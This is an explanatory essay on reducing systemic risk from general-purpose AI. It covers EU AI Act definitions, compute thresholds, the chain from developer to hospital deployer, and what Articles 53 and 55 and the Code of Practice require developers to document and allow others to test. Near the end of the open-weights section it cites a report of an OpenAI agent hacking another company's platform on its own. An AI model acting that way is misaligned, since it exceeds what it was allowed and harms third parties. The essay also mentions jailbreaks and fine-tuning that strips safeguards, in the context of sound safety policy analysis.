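# Reducing systemic risk from general-purpose AI through model design, capability documentation and access for deployers

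## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the chain from developer to deployer

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many tasks and that other organisations can build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A small number of companies train the leading models, while many firms, hospitals, schools and public offices use them, often through products built by others. An error in one model can therefore appear in many places at once. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, can reduce this danger by how it designs the model, by documenting how well the model performs each class of task, and by giving those who build on it enough access to test it in their own setting. People disagree about how much each of these measures achieves and whether the developer is the right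 party to carry them out.

### What makes a model general-purpose

When a model is built for one task, everyone involved knows its use during development. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its engineers train a model on past applications and the outcome of each loan, then run it on records they held back and count how often it is right. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that this kind of test works because the testers know what to measure and what sort of input the model will receive, and because another team with the same records can repeat the test. Developer and customer often build the model together, so both can foresee most of the ways it might hurt someone.

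A general-purpose model has no such starting point. The developer of a language model takes an enormous body of text, masks words in it and trains the model to fill the gaps, a method called self-supervision because the answers come from the text itself. To fill gaps well on any subject, the model has to form some internal representation of how words relate. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to grasping the words' meaning. The model then uses the same representation to draft a contract, write a children's story or debug code. The possible harms vary with the use and can include an invented precedent in the contract, unsuitable material in the story or a security hole in the code.

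General-purpose models are harder to test because there is no single task to measure. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks, often multiple-choice questions, meant to represent a general ability such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the link between benchmark scores and performance on a real job tenuous, since the questions seldom resemble the work people give models.

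Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. The model is a network of connected processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Together, the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. A customer with sufficient access can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. This can happen without the customer knowing how the developer made the model or the developer knowing what the customer wants it for. Wang and colleagues consider a fine-tuned model still general-purpose, even if its new owner wants only one kind of prediction from it.

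The EU AI Act makes general-purpose AI models a legal category. According to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, such a model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, however the developer brings it to market. How wide the range of tasks must be is a matter of judgement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a model limited to biology as general-purpose, provided it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and draw up treatment plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers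 can adapt models of this type to other tasks. The report's examples of narrow AI are programs that play chess or rank search results.

Most people use a model only as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The European Commission also regards AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as systems that typically contain at least one general-purpose model. A developer can have full control of a model but no say over the system that another company builds around it.

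### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of organisations that develop, adapt and use a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears.

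Because capability is hard to measure and computation is fairly easy to count, the Act also sets a numerical threshold. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about twelve days. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities present no systemic risk. The Commission can also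 designate a model below the threshold if it finds the capabilities or the impact equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

The exact figure is a choice. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, noted that the American executive order then in force set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Wang and colleagues object to compute thresholds more generally because they cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. A harmless climate model may need vast computation, while a bot that spreads misinformation may need hardly any. The climate example is a weak objection to the European rule, which covers only general-purpose models. The misinformation example is harder to answer, especially since developers now obtain capable small models by distillation, which trains a small model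 to imitate a larger one's outputs. Still, a regulator can check a compute figure before anyone has been harmed, and Wang and colleagues accept such proxies as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that rules about uses cannot practically address.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in a different sense, and note the difference. They mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The harm comes from how deployment changes people's behaviour, organisations and social structures, rather than from the model's capabilities in themselves.

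Help with biological weapons is a systemic risk only in the European sense. It fits the Act's definition well because it comes from advanced capability and threatens public health on a large scale. But Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use, and it does not depend on wide adoption, since one determined user might be enough. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

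Freelance writing is an example of the reverse. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. They class labour-market effects as systemic, though they add that national studies from Denmark and the United States find no discernible effect on overall employment. The Act's definition fits this case badly because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, as Gipiškis and colleagues record, and a model of that quality is now far from the most advanced but could still take over much routine writing.

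Much of what a deployer has reason to worry about falls between these two cases. For example, hundreds of medical products might use the same middling model for translation, and it might regularly garble dosages in one language. Because the model is widely used but not exceptionally capable, the Commission could bring it under the rules for systemic risk only by designating it for its impact. When considering what developers can do, it is therefore more useful to define systemic risk broadly, as a risk of large-scale harm that spreads because one model is very capable or very widely used.

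### From the developer to the patient

Take a hypothetical product, a program that turns a doctor's notes into a letter for the patient in the patient's own language.

The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, which the Act calls the model's "provider". It knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this information private, partly for defensible reasons such as trade secrets and security. The developer can also change the weights that all its customers share. But Wang and colleagues argue that many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard, if not impossible, for its developer to foresee.

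Customers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Customers can then alter their own copies as deeply as they like, but the developer can no longer recall the model, and people can run it where nobody monitors what they do.

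The software firm that makes the letter-writing program is the downstream provider, since it integrates the model into a product. It knows the task, writes the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, decides which documents the model can use, adds its own checks and perhaps fine-tunes the model. These decisions matter a lot, because prompting and fine-tuning can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same job. But if the letters in Somali come out wrong, the firm may be unable to tell whether the training data contained too little Somali, and it cannot repair the weights through an ordinary API. It can work around the fault or look for another supplier, though there are few.

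The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. The hospital knows which languages its patients read, how rushed the doctor signing the letters is, and what happens when a patient misreads a dose. It can keep the program out of some wards, ask for a second reader or stop using it. It may not know which model the program uses. Its main safeguard is the attention of its staff, which can lapse. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

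The patient is at the end of the chain. She may be the only one who can compare the letter with what the doctor told her. She can ask about a discrepancy if she notices it, but she has no control over the program and may not realise that a program wrote the letter. If she takes the wrong dose, finding the cause will be slow because, as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody can cleanly separate the model's contribution to the result from the product's after fine-tuning and integration.

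One company can be both the developer and the downstream provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In other cases, a hosting service or fine-tuning specialist sits between the two. In longer chains, the companies with the most control over the model tend to know the least about where it is used.

### What the developer can do about it

Design choices are the developer's decisions about training data, training method, default behaviour and built-in filters. They are meant to address faults that customers cannot fix in the model themselves, since the hospital and, in most cases, the software firm have no access to its weights. The developer can fix such a fault once for every customer who takes the new version. It can also prevent some faults, and Bengio and colleagues point to research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But design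 choices can introduce faults too. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer that wanted a friendlier chatbot could therefore make the patient letters less reliable without knowing they exist.

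The software firm has to choose a model without having seen most of the developer's test results, and documentation addresses that gap. Model documentation is the written account of a model's properties, tests, intended uses and limits. Documentation by capability category reports performance separately for each class of tasks, such as medical reasoning or translation. A single overall grade would be of little use because models' abilities are so uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, yet do worse in languages that are rare in their training data and have trouble counting the objects in a picture. The software firm needs to know how well a model handles medicine and Somali, and ideally medical tasks in Somali. European law already requires developers to pass some information down the chain,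 though Smith and colleagues note that regulators can obtain more than downstream providers can.

Access for evaluation in context is meant to supply knowledge that nobody in the chain yet has, by allowing the model to be tested inside the deployer's own system, on its own tasks, data and users. The developer cannot run this test for a product it has never seen, and the hospital cannot learn the result from a document about the model alone. Wang and colleagues hold that testing a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal harms that arise from the combination of model and application. Some medical evidence is consistent with this view. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. How thoroughly an outside party can test depends on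 its level of access, which ranges from sending text through an API and reading the replies, to fine-tuning the model, to holding its weights. With API access alone, the software firm could run a thousand old case notes through its program and ask doctors to mark the letters, but it may need more access to find out why the Somali ones fail.

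## Should the developer or the deployer carry the burden?

Careful design, documentation and testing cost money, and who should pay became a political question while the EU was drafting its AI Act. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the European Commission's first proposal, of April 2021, attached its documentation and accountability requirements to high-risk uses of AI. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer would have escaped these requirements unless it significantly adapted the model for a high-risk use. Companies, campaigners and academics then argued for more than two years about whether to close that gap. Few wanted one party to carry the whole burden, but they disagreed about which faults each party should answer for and what a developer can reasonably know.

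### The developer, because it made the model

Gebru and colleagues, who included the heads of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, wanted the law to cover developers. The institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* reports that more than 50 organisations and individuals signed in support. Gebru and colleagues were mainly concerned about faults that originate in the model. Language models can produce hate speech, and they sometimes memorise and repeat private information from their training data, such as phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Gebru and colleagues argue that these harms occur in every product built on the model, however a customer adapts it, and that only changing the model can address them.

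A software firm can put a filter between the model and the user that blocks anything that looks like a phone number. But every firm would have to build its own filter, some would not bother, and such a filter cannot recognise a stranger's medical history. The developer can avoid these problems for every firm by removing personal records from the training data.

Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, make a similar argument about scale for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the risks of new technologies. A flaw in one model can do damage in several sectors at once, and an attacker who corrupts a model by feeding it harmful data can affect many of its other users. Brakel and Uuk therefore want developers to deal with such harms at the source. They add that developers have the money and knowledge to do so, whereas the overwhelming majority of downstream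 companies are small or medium-sized.

Customers cannot easily make up for a developer that does nothing. Gebru and colleagues point out that in most cases customers can neither examine the training data nor see what the developer's evaluations left out. Reed, Austria and colleagues add in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that the firms that adapt a model for the settings where the harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. Innovation, often cited as a reason not to regulate, can also be a reason to have rules for developers. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation concerned with responsible AI, that leaving developers out of the Act could stifle innovation because their customers would have to make the systems compliant on their own.

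Exempting developers could also encourage them to shift liability to their customers. One draft of the Act, from the Council of the EU, would have released a developer from its duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses and it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compare this to website privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people what happens to their data. A developer could sell a model to everyone, forbid the risky uses in a document that few people read, and leave its customers with the liability. Gebru and colleagues accept that customers should answer for the particular setting in which they use a model, but object to making them answer for data and design choices that only the developer controls.

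Industry groups replied that nobody can assess uses that do not exist yet. In a joint statement, BSA, a software trade association, and its co-signatories objected that developers would have to assess the risks of every possible use before selling a model, which they called "virtually impossible". This kind of argument generally has support in law. Wang and colleagues explain that people are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen, which is why courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes people organise by phone.

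The objection applies to a duty to vet all uses in advance, but not to a duty to search the model for memorised medical records, which a developer can do without knowing who will buy it. Gebru and colleagues ask for this second kind of check, on data and design, before release. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because a telephone, unlike a model, does not produce the content it carries. Wang and colleagues themselves refuse to exempt developers, because developers keep access to the core of the system, can control what they release, and are so few that everyone downstream depends on them.

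Brakel and Uuk go further and propose "know your customer" checks, an idea borrowed from finance. A developer would record each customer's intended use and planned modifications, then check from time to time that the customer was keeping to them. If it found a risk, it could ask for changes or withdraw access. Customers would report failures, much as they report software bugs. The checks would give developers some of the foresight that BSA says they lack, but a customer would have to describe its product to a supplier that may be planning a rival one. Brakel and Uuk would therefore forbid checks that give developers competitively sensitive information, though it is hard to describe a product's use without revealing something of commercial value. The checks also require a list of customers, which a developer does not have if it publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

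### The deployer, because harm depends on use

BSA and its co-signatories wanted the law to cover only high-risk situations, not "a whole technology". Wang and colleagues give a more careful reason for preferring rules about uses. The possible harms differ so much between uses that a rule covering every use of a model can be based on little except technical properties, such as the model's size, which makes it broad in scope and shallow in substance. Companies can also avoid such a rule by switching techniques. When the EU restricted crops made with recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

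The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. The essay starts with an example in which someone asks a chatbot for an email telling a colleague that a project is due tonight and that she must open the attached file. Office workers send messages like this all the time, but a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or installing harmful software, can use exactly the same words. The harmful part is the attachment, which the person making the request doesn't need to show the model.

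Whether a piece of text is safe depends on what someone does with it, but the model receives only the request, and a criminal can leave out anything suspicious. Better training cannot supply what was left out, so the developer has to choose between a model that sometimes helps criminals and one that refuses to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to break its rules. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but that would not stop a model from writing the phishing email, because doing so breaks no rule. Similarly, a model that wrote only true sentences could still help someone spread disinformation, by summarising true news stories that the person then places in a misleading context. The defences that work are those used where the attack happens. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web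 addresses, which have been improving for a couple of decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They write that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker would ask a model along the way concern ordinary synthetic biology. To be sure of giving no help, the model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

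This is much less convincing than the email case, and a footnote to the essay helps to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the subject has consented, so these images are just like the emails. They agreed, but added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudity at all, because a wrong refusal does so little harm compared with a wrong answer. By that standard, refusing to write emails would ruin a chatbot for office work, while refusing to explain how to make a virus more contagious would inconvenience a few scientists, to whom the developer could give access in another way. Withholding only the most dangerous steps might be enough, even if the model still gave some help. Suppliers of laboratory materials can check who is buying, but nothing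 like a spam filter exists for a pathogen once someone has released it.

The essay's factual premise is also dated. The essay appeared in March 2024, before the 2025 tests in which developers could not rule out such help for novices.

Wang and colleagues make an exception for severe risks where rules about uses are impractical, provided that the risk is attributable to the technology and the rule does more good than harm. Phishing does not qualify, since defences outside the model exist and work fairly well. Weapons knowledge plausibly does, though anyone who thinks that laboratory skill is the real obstacle will dispute how much of the risk is attributable to the model. The two cases support O'Keefe's (2024) conclusion that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. He argues this in *AI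 Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

People who cite the original essay in favour of developers tend to overlook that it is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They exclude excessive reliance on flawed medical or legal advice altogether, and say it makes sense to study the model for such harms. A letter in Somali that gives a patient the wrong dose is a fault of this kind, since nobody is misusing the model and it may simply be bad at Somali.

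The essay doesn't place the burden on deployers either. The email providers that run the scanners may have no connection with the chatbot's developer or the company that built a product on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society. They think that developers, who profit from the good uses, morally ought to bear some of the burden of the bad ones, but they see no legal way to make them. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. This is easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to respond to each request as it comes. They would also have outsiders look for misuse, because developers have good reason not to. A developer that discovers how useful its model is to hackers, and can't prevent that use,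 must either release the model knowingly or not release it at all.

### Open weights, so that deployers can do it themselves

Much of the case against burdening deployers rests on what they cannot see or change. Advocates of open weights reply that developers choose to impose these limits. If the software firm behind the patient letters could download the model, it could test it freely, train it further on good Somali medical texts, and keep using a version that works even after the developer releases an update. Outside researchers could look for faults too. In *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, the Mozilla Foundation asked lawmakers to allow for the special nature of open source, partly to protect research into general-purpose models.

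Downloading a model gives a downstream company access, but not the other two things that Gebru and colleagues said such companies lack: resources and the ability to reduce the risks. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, agrees that a company with an open model can inspect more and may then have to share responsibility for its own modifications. But he thinks it unrealistic to expect a small firm to retrain a large model to fix a basic fault. It could reasonably document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the developer makes the fundamental improvements. Having the weights does not give a firm the training data either, so it may confirm that the Somali letters are bad without learning why.

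Open weights also weaken the best argument for fixing problems at the source, because a developer's correction does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Teichmann reports that European law relaxes some duties for open models, on the ground that their developers have given up control. This reasoning is somewhat odd, since the developer chose to give up control and knew more about the model than anyone who downloaded it. The usual defence is that the public gets something valuable in exchange. Mozilla supports open source but still wanted duties for the original developers as well as for companies that adapt their models to high-risk uses.

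Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if most defences sit outside the model, publishing its weights may make little difference to safety. They propose measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. With other researchers, they found that this risk was low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The software finding is more than two years old and needs retesting. Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report from July 2026 of an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform by itself.

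### Each for what it controls

The idea of sharing the burden appeared early in the debate. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), which came from civil society groups, called for the law to cover developers and to divide responsibility according to each party's control, resources and capabilities.

Reed and colleagues give the clearest reason for dividing the burden, which is that developers know the model while deployers know how it is used. A deployer may never hear of a model's known faults, because companies further up the supply chain keep them confidential. Sometimes nobody has noticed the fault, or it arises only when one company's software interacts with another's. Any company that carried the whole burden would therefore be responsible for things it did not know about or control. The researchers would still leave the main responsibility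 with the organisation that uses the AI in its regulated work, such as a bank. Microsoft, which both supplies AI and sells products built on it, funded their research, though they take responsibility for the views expressed.

The difficulty is deciding what the developer should do and what the deployer should do. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides these responsibilities for one kind of harm, the unfair treatment of social groups. A law about hiring software can require, for example, that a program select applicants from one group at no less than 80% of the rate for another. Raman and colleagues argue that no such figure makes sense for a general-purpose model, because fairness depends on the use. They give the example of American property deeds, some of which still contain old clauses barring people of certain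 races from owning or living in a house. A model trained never to produce racist language may be no good for finding these clauses.

They therefore prescribe what each party must find out and disclose, without settling who should carry the burden. Developers should study how their training decisions affect a model's outputs, which researchers still understand poorly. A developer without the means to do this research should release enough information for others to do it. Developers should also disclose which companies use their models and for what, so that investigators can trace a harm back to its source.

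Companies that deploy the model deal more directly with people, so they have different duties. Raman and colleagues want them to disclose what they use the model for, how it adapts to individual users and, with safeguards for privacy, which social groups those users belong to. Deployers should test the system before and after release, on both real and artificial examples, and let outsiders test it too. For example, speech recognition programs make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure that error rate, but only someone in the courtroom would notice that the mistakes are entering the official transcript and may affect a judgment.

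A company could comply with all of this by reporting that its program fails some group of users, and then carry on selling the program unchanged. Raman and colleagues concede that information does not guarantee accountability and that collecting it can expose vulnerable people to surveillance. But publicity has sometimes been enough. They cite audits of predictive policing systems that caused such an outcry that the police suspended or substantially changed the systems. They also expect developers to deal with egregious faults directly. More basically, they argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules about outcomes. They are therefore more lenient than Gebru and colleagues on the important question of training data, which they do not currently ask developers to disclose, partly because it is hard to know what to conclude from it.

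Teichmann's scheme covers all kinds of harm and divides duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Whoever controls a part of the system should answer for that part. Whoever can foresee a harm should guard against it, so a developer should guard against general dangers such as disinformation, and a hospital against doctors trusting the program too much. Those who profit should carry a fair part of the cost, as polluters pay for cleanup. Each duty should go to someone with the skill and resources to perform it.

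The scheme assigns responsibility sensibly in the case of the patient letters. If the model repeats other people's medical records, the developer should act, because it controls the training and has the experts. If doctors sign letters without reading them, the hospital should act, because the developer cannot supervise its wards. The hospital is also the one that can check the program against its own patients' records.

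In other cases, the four principles place the burden on different parties. A developer that has published its model's weights still has the skill and perhaps some of the profit, but no longer controls the copies. A three-person company that fine-tunes a model for legal advice controls its version but has little ability to test it. Teichmann believes that under his scheme nobody has to do more than they can and nobody can escape responsibility by blaming someone else. But he does not rank the principles, and in these cases the answer depends on which comes first. He suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and who can fix it, but here that may be two different companies or nobody.

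A divided burden can also leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. Wang and colleagues describe how product liability law usually avoids this: everyone in the chain of sale is liable to the victim, and the court lets them settle among themselves who finally pays. Component makers are generally liable only for a defective component or for their share in a faulty assembly. That rule depends on distinguishing the component from the product, which is often impossible after fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues expect longer and costlier lawsuits.

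### Where the facts matter

The disagreement is partly about values, especially whether those who profit should pay, but much of it is about facts. Five factual questions matter most.

Putting the burden on developers makes the most sense if the safeguards they build into a model still work in other people's products. If a customer can remove those safeguards by fine-tuning, even by accident, correcting the model at the source protects far fewer people than Gebru and colleagues hope.

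Almost everyone who wants developers and deployers to share the burden relies on documentation to pass knowledge from one company to the next, but the documentation may not inform anyone. For example, a software firm could read all of a developer's documents and still not know whether the model can write about insulin in Somali.

The case for giving duties to deployers depends on testing in context finding faults that the developer's tests miss. If it mostly finds the same faults, thousands of hospitals will be paying to repeat work the developer has already done.

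Such testing requires access to the model, and people disagree about how expensive that access is and how much it helps those who want to misuse the model. Advocates of open weights think the expense and the help to misusers are small compared with what deployers gain.

The last uncertainty is who would notice a failure shared by many deployments. A hospital sees only its own letters. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the requests but seldom learns what happened to the patient, and a developer that has published the weights may see neither the requests nor the outcomes. If the same wrong dose appears in forty hospitals, each may treat it as an isolated error.

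## What European and American law asks developers to pass on

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the developer is responsible for the model, the downstream provider for the product it builds on the model, and the deployer for how it uses the product. This division only works if what the developer knows reaches the other two. According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 101*, companies that build on a model need to understand it well, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. But the developer's duty to inform covers only the downstream provider, not the deployer, and requires the developer to hand over documents, not to open the model for testing.

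### What Article 53 gives downstream providers

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documentation up to date. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. It is available on request to the authorities, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

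Article 53 mentions evaluation results only in connection with the authorities. Annex XII, which sets the minimum information developers must give downstream providers, does not list test results. The list, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and how the model interacts with other software. It also covers the model's architecture, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

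The firm that makes the patient letters could therefore receive every item in Annex XII and still not know how well the model writes Somali. It could object that a good understanding of a translation model's limitations requires knowing which languages the model handles badly. That seems a fair reading, since the annex is only a minimum. But the Act does not define "good understanding", so the firm would have to argue the point with its supplier.

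The developer can also withhold trade secrets from downstream providers, because Article 53 makes the duty to inform them subject to the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. The authorities do receive trade secrets, but must keep them confidential.

Article 53 does not entitle the hospital to information from the developer, because the hospital uses the system but does not build it. The hospital relies on what the software firm chooses to tell it or has to tell it under other rules. If the hospital built the letter program itself, it would count as a downstream provider and could ask the developer directly.

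Some open models are exempt from both accounts. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. One defence of the exemption is that the paperwork might deter small teams from publishing anything. This is a better defence than the one Teichmann reports, that the developer gives up control of the model, because the developer can still write down what it found when it tested the model.

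The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. But a moderately capable open model that translates for hundreds of medical products would probably remain exempt, so the companies using it would have no right to documentation under Article 53, however many patients read its translations. Customers of older models may have to wait for documentation, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

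### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. However, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

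The chapter has three measures. Under Measure 1.1, the developer must have the documentation ready when it puts the model on the market, and may use a standard form. It must update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release. Those old versions could matter to a patient harmed by a letter from a model that the developer has since replaced. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended changes.

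Measure 1.2 is the most useful to downstream providers. The developer must publish contact details for information requests and give downstream providers the parts of the documentation intended for them. If they need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own system, or to comply with the Act, they can ask for it, and the developer must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

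Suppose the software firm asks how the model performed on medical texts in Somali. If the developer has run that test, the firm has a strong claim to the result, because the measure refers to integration into the firm's own system. If the developer has never run it, the firm is probably entitled only to be told so, since the measure is about supplying information and does not expressly require the developer to produce new results. That answer would still be useful, because the firm would know it had to run the test itself.

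The limit for trade secrets also applies here. A developer could plausibly withhold details of how it put together its training data, but would find it harder to argue that an error rate in Somali is a trade secret. In practice, the developer first decides what to withhold, and the deploying firm can't judge whether information it hasn't seen is secret.

Some large developers did not make these commitments. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still binds both companies, but it does not set a 14-day deadline.

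### Who has a right to test

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four further duties (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

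These duties can benefit a hospital without giving it any information. If the developer removes a dangerous ability from the model, every customer is safer, including those who never knew about it. But the duties mostly address risks outside the hospital's daily worries. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that gives wrong doses in one language would rarely pose a risk of this kind.

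The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how to meet these duties. A developer has to choose safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning meant to remove them. The suggested methods include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. Developers can also give other companies tools for reducing the risk in their own products.

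Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the risks the developer found, the safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Downstream providers do not receive this report. The developer must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A downstream provider could learn from the summary how the developer tested whether the model would help with weapons, but probably little about how well it translates.

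The chapter also requires evaluation by independent outsiders unless, for instance, the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can study systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, describes outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That slightly overstates the law, because Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outsiders. A developer that hasn't signed the Code might therefore try to do without them.

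In the chapter, downstream companies are mainly sources of information for the developer. The developer should take account of how they use the model and tell them how to report serious incidents. This can help the developer learn of faults that appear only in finished products, but the information goes to the developer rather than to the downstream companies that need it.

Under Articles 53 and 55 and the Code, downstream providers have a right to information about a model but no right to test it, and deployers have neither right. A software firm can test the model as a paying customer, but the developer sets the terms and the price and can refuse anything beyond ordinary access. Only the AI Office can demand access for an evaluation.

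Article 25(4) of the Act comes closest to an exception. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. General-purpose models count as components here, even if they are open. "Technical access" could include access for testing, but the two companies have to negotiate how much, and a small firm has little leverage over one of the few developers of leading models.

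This rule, like most others on high-risk systems, does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

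The postponement also weakens the duty to inform. Article 53 requires developers to give downstream providers what they need to comply with their own obligations, and most of those obligations now start sixteen months later than planned. A company that sells software for sorting CVs or scoring exams, both high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, can still demand the information it needs to understand the model well. But until December 2027 it can't argue that it needs a particular test result to meet the high-risk rules.

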